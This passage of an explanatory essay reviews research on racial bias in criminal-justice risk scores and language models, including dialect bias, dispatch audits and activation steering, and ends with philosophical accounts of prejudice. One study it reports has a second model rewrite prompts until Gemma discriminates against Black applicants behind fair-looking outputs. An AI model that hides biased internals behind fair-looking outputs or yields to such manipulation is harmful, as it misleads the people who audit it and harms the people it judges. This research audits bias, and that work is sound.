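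The last option is to predict an outcome that the records measure better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on how many officers patrol an area. If A and B missed court equally often, their scores would be equal without any adjustment. But a judge would learn little from those scores about whether a defendant was dangerous.

Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using arrests for violent offences, which would also remove the bias if police caught the same share of violent offenders in A and B. But in the 16-state data, police caught 62% of white offenders and 44% of Black offenders in aggravated assaults. If those rates applied to A and B respectively, B would look about 29% less violent than A even if both groups committed the same number of assaults.

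Violent rearrests are also uncommon, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. Angwin and colleagues reported that only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. The racial disparity in errors also remained when the predicted outcome was violent crime. ProPublica found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly scored as higher risk for violence.

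### What judges do with the scores

A biased score harms a defendant only if it influences someone's decision. After reviewing the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one analysis they cover, which pooled 22 observational studies, courts jailed fewer people after adopting the tools and reoffending fell slightly, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

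The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment in some cases, chosen at random. They followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without one. The result was the same across sex and race. Presumably the judges would have made many of the same decisions without the recommendations.

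Judges often override the scores, and the overrides can add bias. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score (quoted in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai). Correcting the scores would not have removed that difference. The scores also influenced Virginia judges less over time, which is evidence against the common fear that judges will come to defer to a machine.

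Risk scores can affect decisions in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts about pretrial hearings, which often last only a few minutes. The judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive conditions when they faced heavy caseloads or public scrutiny. If this is common, scores that are too high may do more harm than scores that are too low do good, because a judge who wants to detain someone can cite a high score and ignore a low one.

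## How language models link groups with crime

Language models can learn the skew in policing from text about arrests, such as news reports and crime novels, whereas risk tools such as COMPAS learn it from records of people and their outcomes.

Suppose a newspaper reports all 90 arrests from the example of groups A and B, and every story names the person's group. Sixty stories mention B and 30 mention A. A model trained on these stories would learn to predict B two-thirds of the time after the words "police arrested a member of group". That prediction is accurate for this newspaper, but both groups committed the same number of offences, so the label bias in the arrest records has passed into the text. The newspaper could also add its own skew. If it printed only half of the stories about A, the model would predict B 80% of the time.

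*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes older programs that represent a word's meaning by the words that tend to appear near it. When trained on ordinary text, these programs reproduce associations much like the ones psychologists measure in people.

Associations between groups and crime can affect a language model's judgements because the model produces those judgements by predicting words. If a prompt describes a defendant and asks for a verdict, the model assigns probabilities to "convicted" and "acquitted", and any detail that tended to accompany one of those words in the training text can shift those probabilities. It is unclear how much of the link between race and crime in these models comes from arrests, because writers can also repeat old stereotypes without any crime data.

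Most developers then train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This discourages openly racist answers, but it may do little about associations that the people comparing answers never see.

### The same message in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate covert dialect bias in language models. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and then describe the speaker. They put tweets in prompts that never mentioned race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream",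 and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, which are more realistic but can differ in topic as well as grammar.

They put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various next words. For the paired tweets, the score for a word is

association = average of log (probability after the African American English tweet / probability after the Standard American English tweet)

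If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the other, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means that the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' adjectives with those in a series of American studies, begun in 1933, that asked people to pick the traits most typical of ethnic groups. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with the dialect ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies. The covert associations were more negative overall than any the human studies had recorded. When the prompt named Black people openly, the associations were much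 more positive.

The researchers then set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit the defendant of an unspecified crime. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In the other, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between a life sentence and a death sentence. They chose death in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. The differences ran in the same direction for every model except T5, which did not fit the pattern for death sentences and could not be used in the conviction test.

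The overall rates mean little, because a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of two words for how likely each was without any tweet, then counted the likelier word as the model's decision, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use might have declined to answer. The gap between the dialects is more informative, but the percentages combine paired and unpaired tweets, so some of the gap may reflect differences in topic. Hofmann and colleagues say the paired and unpaired tweets gave broadly consistent results.

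Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text did not support the idea that the models simply penalise unusual English. Each of the eight grammatical features tested, such as "ain't" or a missing "is", evoked the stereotypes on its own, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

### What preference training changes

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no preference training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had some. On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the average rating of the adjectives the models linked with openly named Black people rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked with the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain. Larger models showed less overt bias but more covert bias than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that developers filter out overt racism because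 they recognise it, while common preference data contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways too. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by applying preference training themselves to two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral. All three training methods they tried left the covert associations largely unchanged, while the overt ones changed more easily. But the covert pattern in Llama 3 differed from the one in the earlier study, linking both very negative and very positive traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Preference training's failure to remove covert bias therefore seems more general than the particular stereotype found in the earlier study.

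A model can also show biased associations when the prompt names the group. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models with preference training, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. On one standard test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it had too little information for 98% of the ambiguous questions. Bai and colleagues then gave the models a shuffled list of words and asked them to write "black" or "white" after each. Their score is

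bias = share of "black" words that are negative + share of "white" words that are positive − 1

Random pairing gives a score of about 0. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive words with "white", for the maximum score of 1. The models also paired "black" with words for guilt and with weapons.

The researchers then asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people, such as which of two job candidates should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretary's job. Biases were weaker in decisions than in word pairing, and the models refused about a fifth of the decision prompts. They refused most often when the prompts concerned guilt or weapons, so the study provides the least evidence about decisions on the subjects closest to crime.

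Later models show the same split. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little stereotyping in answers to direct questions but much more in answers to indirect ones, in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that preference training reduced a model's open racial bias but increased its bias in a word-pairing task. They compared two versions of Llama 3 70B that differ only in whether they were trained further after the first stage. With the further training, agreement with statements openly linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the word-pairing task, stereotyped answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased.

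When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure for the trained model was 38.5%, a slight bias in the other direction. When they made clear that the words meant colours, it was 93.6%, almost the same as in the original task. The trained model seems to have processed "black" as a colour, which did not set off the safeguards it had learned for race. Sun and colleagues still count the pairing as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging outputs, but if the model read "black" as a colour, the word-pairing test is weaker evidence of an association with Black people.

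### Dialect bias in newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, on the same 2,019 paired tweets. Each model rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers divided the average gap between the two dialects by the standard deviation of the gaps. On this measure, 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

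When the models rated tweets one at a time, most gaps were small to moderate. All three models rated African American English as less articulate, with gaps of about 0.6 to 0.7, but their ratings for determination were almost the same for both versions. When a model was given both versions of a tweet side by side, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters whenever a model ranks people against each other.

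Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt did not generally remove the bias and often increased it. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, but the two results may be compatible. Hofmann and colleagues' overt test named Black people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled the tweet as African American Vernacular English. Preference training may discourage insults to a racial group without affecting how a model rates a dialect.

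The researchers tried to correct Llama by training it to give both versions the rating it had given the standard one. This helped with some traits but worsened the results for others, especially in side-by-side comparisons.

### Emergency calls in English and Mandarin

The closest test to police work is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), which gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, transcripts of invented emergency calls. The models had to assign each call one of five priority levels, from no police response (1) to an immediate specialised response (5).

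The test used 15 calls, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In five calls, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and gave no race in the other. In another five, one version added Muslim dress or a Muslim name, and in the last five, a person's sex changed. With two languages and 30 repetitions, this produced 19,800 classifications. The table shows the average size of the change in priority, whether up or down.

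| Detail changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim dress or name | 0.210 levels | 0.176 levels |
| Woman instead of man | 0.079 levels | 0.154 levels |
| "Black man" instead of no race | 0.109 levels | 0.055 levels |

Almost all of the shift in priority came from ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument. The average shift was 0.207 levels in those calls and 0.015 in calls about violence in progress. If the caller reported a stabbing, the models assigned the same high priority whatever the suspect looked like.

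The direction of the effect was less consistent than simple stereotyping would explain. In English, describing a drunk man outside a bar as Black raised the priority by 0.12 levels. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered it by 0.22. Seven of the 11 models lowered it and one raised it. There was no clear effect for a stolen bicycle, a street fight or a stabbing. Muslim dress or a Muslim name raised the priority of an abandoned bag in most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority of the man at the monument by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin.

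Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for race, but say they cannot confirm this from their data. The comparison call gave no race, so the phrase "Black man" added both a race and a fuller description, and the fuller description may have lowered the priority instead. A third version with a white man would have separated the two effects. A lower priority also does not necessarily favour anyone, since it could mean slower help for a frightened caller.

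The averages in the table ignore direction, so random variation can only raise them, and even an unbiased but erratic model would score above zero. The 30 repetitions used only ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, at settings that remove most randomness, so they are closer to ten separate observations than to 30. The reported significance levels therefore probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

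US call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, according to a federal report that Guey and colleagues cite. They also cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which models advised whether to call the police about surveillance footage. The advice was inconsistent and varied with the make-up of the neighbourhood.

Few published studies test language models as predictors of reoffending. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) used the COMPAS data to ask two language models whether a person would reoffend within two years. The study was meant to try out a method for making the answers fairer, not to audit a tool in use. Any test on these data has the old problem that the recorded outcome is a new arrest, which is not the same as a new offense. A newer problem is that the records have been public since 2016, so a model's training text may include them or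 articles about them.

### Altering the representation of race inside a model

The studies described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also look at *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing a text. If they find a pattern that corresponds to a group, they can strengthen or remove it and see whether the model's answer changes.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each tending to respond to one kind of content. They looked for the features that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white from the discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to "African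 American", but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police.

The researchers then asked the models whether patients in 500 other hospital notes were at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models also had to explain their answers, and none of the explanations mentioned race.

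This is unusually direct evidence of a link between race and violence inside a model. However, the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, so strengthening it may have added the idea of violence directly, as well as making the patient "more Black". The experiment shows that the model stores these ideas together, but not how much of the effect comes from race alone.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a case in which the outputs looked fair. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer. The researchers added this difference back at one layer:

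new activations = old activations + strength × average difference between Black and white applicants

At some middle layers, this turned nearly all approvals of white applicants into denials. Pushing Black applicants' activations the other way had much less effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, the asymmetry was reversed.

The smallest push in the experiment was five times the average difference, and the largest was 40 times. A name alone never produces activations like that, so the result shows how the stored information could affect a decision if something amplified it. Tripathy and Buckmann argue that this could happen in practice. They found that another language model could rewrite the prompt until Gemma treated applicants with Black names worse, and that slight retraining had a similar effect. Their evidence better supports the claim that Gemma's fair behaviour is fragile than the claim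 that its decisions are unfair.

In the word-pairing task, strengthening the representation of race had the opposite effect. Sun and colleagues took a smaller Llama 3 model's activations for "black" and "white" from a prompt explicitly about race and inserted them into the task. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to treat the two words as racial terms reduced the figure to 42.4%. Depending on the setting, a representation of race can therefore trigger either a stereotype or a safeguard against it.

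This makes it hard to correct a model by deleting race from its activations. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller Gemma to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. Removing it worked less well on more realistic clinical tasks. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) also found and altered patterns for race. According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), this reduced biased decisions more than prompting did, but there was limited evidence that a pattern found in one task would help in others.

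### A stable disposition or the wording of a prompt

The evidence for a stable disposition is strongest for dialect. Models released by different companies over several years generally rated African American English lower on many traits, whether researchers measured word probabilities or asked for ratings. The size of the gap varied widely, and Llama 3 8B showed a more mixed pattern. The evidence that dialect affects verdicts is weaker. It comes mainly from one study of models that are now old, in which the models had to choose between two words and were given no real evidence.

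In Llama 3 70B, the test showed a severe bias against Black people when it used the words "black" and "white", but a mild bias in their favour when names replaced those words. The result depends so much on wording that the test may not measure a single disposition.

A model can have a disposition even if its responses vary, because dispositions show only under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even though it doesn't break when someone sets it down gently. Dialect bias that grows when two texts appear together, or a response to Muslim dress that appears only in ambiguous calls, can still be stable if it recurs whenever those conditions do. To show that it recurs, researchers need many different texts, since repeating one text mostly measures the reaction to that text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) collected 144,402 responses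 from 19 models but, more cautiously, based its main dialect test on the 35 pairs of texts behind them. The dispatch audit had five calls about race, and its two clear effects were in opposite directions.

It is also uncertain how well word associations predict decisions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their study, found that the odds of a biased decision by GPT-4 were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the word-pairing score. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs were part of the text it used to generate the decision, which may explain some of the correlation. GPT-4's decisions were also less biased when the prompt described one person at a time.

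Asking a model to check its answer can also change the result. GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its own responses. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), however, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked a follow-up question.

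## What prejudice is, and whether a risk score can have it

A stable tendency to treat groups differently is not necessarily a prejudice, and philosophers disagree about what else prejudice requires, even in people. A risk score is an easier test case than a language model. It is often little more than a weighted sum, so anyone with the weights can see everything that goes into it.

Most of the relevant philosophy is about racism in individuals. Levy (2016), in *Am I a Racist?*, treats racism as a stand-in for a larger class of prejudices that includes sexism and homophobia. But "racism" and "prejudice" don't mean exactly the same thing. Scott (2025) notes in *Putting Racism Back in the Head* that some writers use "prejudice" only for a kind of belief, while others use it for any negatively charged attitude, and that some think a person can have a racial prejudice without being a full-blown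 racist.

### What each account requires of a person

*Doxastic* accounts treat prejudice as a belief about a group that is false or that the believer keeps in spite of the evidence. In Kwame Anthony Appiah's early version, racists believe that races exist and matter morally, and they irrationally resist evidence to the contrary. This resistance to evidence separates prejudice from an ordinary mistake. Someone who hears that the next town is full of thieves, and drops the idea after a visit, was only misinformed. The psychologist Gordon Allport made the same distinction in a passage that Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord quote in *The Technology of Outrage* (2024).

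Scott thinks such accounts leave out too many people. A child in an isolated community, where every trusted adult repeats the same racist claims, may believe them on the best evidence available. And someone can be afraid of Black people without ever believing that they are dangerous.

*Affective* accounts define prejudice in terms of hostility or contempt. On one version that Levy cites, a racist wants to dominate people of other races and put them down. Levy also classes Jorge Garcia's influential view as affective, but *volitional* is a better description, because the view concerns what a person wills and cares about more than what they feel at a given moment. For Garcia, the core of racism is "hatred, ill-will" towards people because of their assigned race, and callous indifference to them is a less central form. A common objection is that this view excuses people whose only fault is what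 they believe. Scott imagines a boxing coach who thinks Black men are naturally violent, admires violence, and treats Black teenagers at the gym with particular warmth. The coach wishes them well but still seems racist.

*Behavioural* accounts define prejudice by what people do. For the historian George Fredrickson, racism exists only when one group dominates, excludes or tries to eliminate another because of differences it thinks are racial. Levy considers a simpler version, in which a racist is someone disposed to discriminate against people or treat them with disrespect. These accounts are appealing because most of the harm of racism comes from behaviour. They also fit the way people talk about rules and institutions. Hear This Idea's notes to an interview with a philosopher, *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, suggest that people might call a harsh immigration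 policy prejudiced even if the officials who apply it have no false beliefs.

Scott objects with the example of a nervous cyclist who keeps swerving into pedestrians. The cyclist is White and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood, so all the victims are Black, but in a White neighbourhood they would have been White. The cyclist is reckless, but the recklessness doesn't depend on race. Scott also describes a person who shuns Black people only out of fear of a violent, racist family, and who may behave exactly as a real racist would.

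Scott's own, broader account defines a racist attitude as a partly cognitive attitude about racial groups that distorts a person's other attitudes about those groups. How racist someone is depends on how many such attitudes they have and how significant those attitudes are. The attitude can be a belief, a fear, a desire or a half-formed impression. It need not be irrational, hostile or even negative, so the account covers both the child in the isolated community and the boxing coach. The main risk of such a broad account is that it could count nearly everyone as a racist, because nearly everyone has some slightly distorted ideas about other groups. Scott therefore requires a threshold of significance before someone counts as a racist, but leaves that threshold vague.

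### Levy's question about implicit bias

Levy sincerely rejects racism but shows a moderate bias on the implicit association test. In this test, people sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, they press one key for Black faces or unpleasant words and another for White faces or pleasant words. In a later round, the pairings switch. Most White Americans are faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words. Levy asks whether a result like this makes someone a racist, whatever their stated opinions.

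On a doxastic account, which treats prejudice as a matter of belief, the answer depends on whether implicit attitudes are beliefs. Levy places them somewhere between beliefs and mere associations. People will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity has supposedly worn, but less if they hear that someone has washed it since, which suggests that some reasoning is involved. In another experiment, though, people preferred a drink made with sugar from a jar labelled as sugar to one made with sugar from a jar labelled "not poison", as if the word "not" had no effect. Researchers have also taught people that one invented group behaves well and another badly, then explained that they had mixed up the groups. The participants' stated opinions reversed, but their implicit attitudes didn't. Levy firmly concludes that an egalitarian with implicit bias is not a racist by belief, but gives a hesitant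 "yes" for the bias.

The behavioural answer is similar, but for a different reason. One review that Levy cites found that scores on the test explained only 2.2% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour. A rival review reported a correlation of 0.236, which means the scores explained about 5.6%. Levy thinks people's openly held beliefs predict their conduct much better. However, a small effect can still produce thousands of discriminatory acts a day in a large country, and it can deprive one person of a job.

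On an affective account, the answer is again "perhaps, a little". Feelings are harder to control than beliefs, which might count more heavily against Levy, but the feelings researchers have detected are mostly mild, such as a slightly stronger startle reflex at the sight of a Black face. Levy argues that a person can feel uneasy around someone and still wish them well, which is much harder to do while hating them.

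Garcia flatly denies that an implicit bias is racist, arguing that it is "neither a cognitive nor a noncognitive stance against a race". Levy replies that Garcia is wrong to treat implicit biases as mere associations. On Scott's account, such a bias can count as a racist attitude, although one mild bias may not be enough to make someone a racist.

The accounts therefore nearly agree about Levy, but they would disagree about other people, such as the boxing coach, who is racist on Scott's account but not on Garcia's. Some studies find that a person's scores for stereotypes and for negative feelings can differ, so someone could count as prejudiced on a doxastic account but not on an affective one.

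### Applying the accounts to a risk score

The model that used group as its only feature is the clearest candidate for prejudice. It scored members of group A at 3% and members of group B at 6%, although the two groups offended at the same rate, so in effect it contains the rule "add 3 points for B".

If that rule is a belief, it is not obviously false. The developers trained the model to predict arrests, and police did arrest members of B twice as often. But a judge or county official who reads the score as a measure of danger may falsely believe that members of B *offend* twice as often, even if the formula has no beliefs.

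The rule also does very little of what beliefs do. Levy emphasises that people can combine a belief with almost anything else they think, and that beliefs usually respond to evidence. A person who believed that B's members were dangerous might avoid them in the street, refuse to hire them and distrust their testimony. The rule changes one sum. (A language model uses what it has learned in many different tasks, so it is a harder case.)

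A risk score won't change in response to a survey of actual offending unless someone retrains it. Bridewell and colleagues conclude that such a system isn't resisting evidence in the way a prejudiced person does. In people, they say, prejudice shows itself as stubbornness, and we rarely doubt that a prejudiced person could in principle change, whereas existing AI systems can't correct themselves unless someone reprograms or retrains them. Allport's remark doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. It implies that a judgement the person can correct is not prejudice, but leaves open what to call a judgement that nobody could expect the system to correct. Still, Bridewell and colleagues seem right about the ordinary meaning of "prejudice", since we wouldn't call a printed timetable stubborn for listing a cancelled train.

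A risk score clearly has no hostility or contempt. Calling it callous is slightly more plausible, because the formula takes no account of what a wrongful detention does to a person. But callousness normally means failing to care when one could have cared, and a risk score seems no more able to care than a bathroom scale.

Garcia's view does allow things to be racist in a secondary way, when a person's racism "infects" them. The clerk who entered false arrests out of dislike for group B would have produced the same model as honest records of unequal policing. On Garcia's view, the clerk's model could be racist even if the model trained on honest records was not. The second model could also be racist for a different reason, for example because a company knew about the skew and didn't care.

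Behavioural accounts fit a risk score better, because the score consistently treats the groups differently. But it can harm people only if someone reads it, and a judge decides whether to detain a defendant. Fredrickson's definition also requires a dominant group that acts on what it thinks are racial differences. A court or a police force might meet that condition, but a formula can't on its own.

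The cyclist is a useful test for models that don't use race. In the main version of the neighbourhood example, X had the higher score only because most of B lived there and police caught more of B's offenders. So the score depended on group, through the training data, in a way that the cyclist's swerving didn't. In the other version, police made more arrests in X regardless of who lived there, so X would have had the higher score even if its residents had all belonged to A, which makes that model much more like the cyclist. The two models could produce similar gaps between groups, so you can't tell from the gaps alone which kind a court is using.

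On Scott's account, the key question is whether the score distorts anything, and it does if people use it to estimate offending. But the definition also requires whatever has the bias to have other attitudes about the group that the bias distorts, and a risk score has none. The attitudes it can distort are the judge's. Scott compares two football referees, one blackmailed into ignoring a team's fouls and one too patriotic to believe that the team is committing any. Only the patriotic referee's *thinking* is biased. A risk score, which has no thoughts, resembles the blackmailed referee in that its outputs can be biased without biased thinking.

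Scott also allows that a racist attitude can be built from several beliefs, none of them racist alone. For example, someone may believe that a group tends to have a certain trait, that people with the trait tend to have some other property, and that this property is objectionable. A model that combines neighbourhood, school and earlier arrests may look similar because no single weight refers to race, but the person in Scott's example connects the trait to the group, and the model need not contain that connection.

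Scott applies different standards to algorithms and people. We judge tools by what happens when people use them, so an algorithm with racially biased effects can be racist in the sense that applies to tools. People are primarily thinking and feeling beings, and Scott argues that judging them only by their results would come uncomfortably close to treating them as mere means. On this view, we can call a risk score racist without saying that it has a racist attitude.

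Some police officers seem prone to see a gun when a Black suspect is holding a phone. Scott (2026), in *Racist perception*, argues that when someone makes such mistakes often enough, it is reasonable to infer that a racist attitude lies behind at least some of them. The same inference is much weaker for a risk score, because skewed labels are a well-understood alternative explanation and would produce the same pattern without any attitude in the model. The temptation to call the score prejudiced may come from how we judge people.

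### Johnson's program with no stereotype in it

Gabbrielle Johnson also argues that programs and people can be biased in the same way. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson begins with a very simple learning method called *k-nearest neighbours*. The program stores past cases with their labels. To classify a new case, it finds the k most similar stored cases and assigns the most common label among them.

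Johnson first uses the method to sort skis from snowboards by length and width. With k set to 5, a new object is labelled "snowboard" if its closest matches are four snowboards and one ski. Johnson then applies the method to people, using age to predict whether someone is good or bad with computers. If the five stored people closest in age to a 70-year-old are 66, 68, 71, 73 and 74, and whoever prepared the data labelled four of them "bad with computers", the 70-year-old gets the same label.

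The program has a list of cases and a way of measuring distance, but no rule that old people are bad with computers. It still sorts people as if it had that rule, though the same code would make the opposite prediction if the labels were reversed. Johnson calls this kind of bias *truly implicit*, because the stereotype is not represented anywhere in the system and emerges from how the cases are distributed.

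The next step concerns people. An elderly academic called Jan is about to join a Zoom interview, and three colleagues each decide that Jan needs help:

- One believes that elderly people are bad with computers, and says so.
- One sincerely believes that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone, and can't explain the offer of help.
- One hasn't thought about Jan's age, but knows that Jan trusts Fox News and concludes from this that Jan is bad with computers. The channel's median viewer is 65, so trust in it can act as a proxy for age.

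Johnson argues that the colleague who can't explain the offer might be biased without having even an unconscious belief about the elderly. The colleague's mind might compare Jan with people the colleague has encountered, much as the program does, and go straight from "Jan is elderly" to "Jan is bad with computers". In that case the human bias would also be truly implicit.

Johnson argues only that the colleague's mind could work this way, and gives no evidence that it does. The experiments Levy cites suggest that at least some implicit attitudes have more structure than a collection of remembered cases, since washing the sweater lowered its price. The program is also too easy to correct. Its next prediction changes if someone fixes the labels, whereas the people who learned they had mixed up two invented groups kept their implicit attitudes.

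The argument also fits some risk scores better than others. A weighted sum with group as an input contains something close to an explicit rule, "add 3 points for B". A weighted sum that uses neighbourhood instead contains a rule only about neighbourhood, so it is more like the colleague who thinks only about Fox News. Johnson acknowledges that the toy program is much simpler than real systems, and expects complex ones to be even less likely to contain explicit stereotypes.

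If the colleague and the program really are alike, someone convinced that the colleague is prejudiced may conclude that the program is too. But someone convinced that a list and a distance formula can't be prejudiced may conclude that the colleague is biased but not prejudiced. Johnson's argument is compatible with both conclusions, because it is about bias in a neutral sense, which covers the ski program as much as the one about age.

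The second reading seems more plausible, at least for the bias taken alone. If the same process sorts skis and people, the process can't be what makes a judgement about people prejudiced. But the colleague, unlike the program, has beliefs about equality that conflict with the bias, and can notice the pattern, feel bad about it and try to change. Levy thinks a full assessment of someone's character depends on questions like these, including how the person acquired the bias and whether it is reasonable to expect them to resist it. So we may have grounds to criticise the colleague that we don't have for the program, even if the same mechanism explains both mistakes.

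Levy's main defence of the egalitarian is that the bias explains only a little of what they do, while their sincere beliefs explain much more. A risk score has no egalitarian beliefs to offset its weights, which explain everything it does. By that measure, though, the program has a weaker defence than the colleague. It avoids the charge of prejudice only because it has so little of the kind of mind that a prejudice would belong to.

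### Domingos and the straight line

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos argues that machine-learning algorithms can no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b. In a 2020 article that Bridewell and colleagues quote, he writes that these algorithms are essentially complex formulas that "know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status".

The comparison works for the untrained formula, which is neutral between the groups because a and b have no values yet. Courts, however, use trained formulas. If x is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A, training on the example's arrests gives a = 3 and b = 3. The formula is then y = 3x + 3, which returns 6% for B and 3% for A, so it is no longer neutral.

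Bridewell and colleagues reply by combining two claims that are popular among AI researchers:

1. People are algorithms.
2. Algorithms cannot be biased.
3. Therefore people cannot be biased.

The conclusion is absurd, so some part of the argument must be wrong. This is awkward for Domingos, who has also argued that the human brain runs a general learning algorithm. Bridewell and colleagues repair the argument by limiting it to general learning algorithms *before they are exposed to data*, when they are not yet socially biased. The new conclusion is that people have no social biases before they have any experience of the world. This is not absurd, but it may be false, because it assumes that people have no inborn tendency to sort each other into groups.

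Domingos could accept all this and still deny that y = 3x + 3 is *prejudiced*, and Bridewell and colleagues agree that it isn't. They argue that to be biased in the way a person can be, a system would have to represent alternatives explicitly, work out which of them fit its norms, use that reasoning to choose, and intentionally act on the choice. A risk score does none of these things. They propose using "bias" for both people and machines and keeping "prejudice" for persons.

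People can meet these conditions even when they act on a bias without weighing any alternatives, as they often do, because the conditions concern what they are *able* to do. The colleague who helps Jan may have acted in an instant, but could stop and reconsider on another occasion.

### Binns on mental states

Philosophers have had a similar debate about discrimination. According to Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Richard Arneson, Thomas Scanlon and Annabelle Lever all hold versions of a *mental state account*, on which discrimination is wrong because of the decision-maker's animosity towards a group or preference for another. If discrimination requires such a state, and algorithms can't have one, then algorithms never discriminate in this sense. Binns adds that their decisions could still be wrong for other reasons.

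Defenders of these accounts have two replies, as Binns explains. The first is to look at the people who built or chose the system, who may have embedded a bias on purpose or negligently ignored a disparity. The second is to look at the people whose judgements the model learned from. Some philosophers think a suitably organised group can be morally responsible for a collective judgement that no single member made. If prejudice shaped the many human decisions a model was trained on, one might criticise its output in a similar way.

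The appeal to past judgements is somewhat persuasive for arrest records, because each arrest label is partly an officer's decision. A score could then summarise thousands of judgements, some of them prejudiced. But the officers never set out as a group to produce a score, and many of them worked before anyone had planned the model. Prejudiced decisions also don't explain all of the skew, since much of the variation in arrests for violence was between places. Both replies attribute the prejudice to people, so neither shows that the model has any. Binns suggests that calling an algorithm "racist" might still be justified as shorthand or for its rhetorical power.

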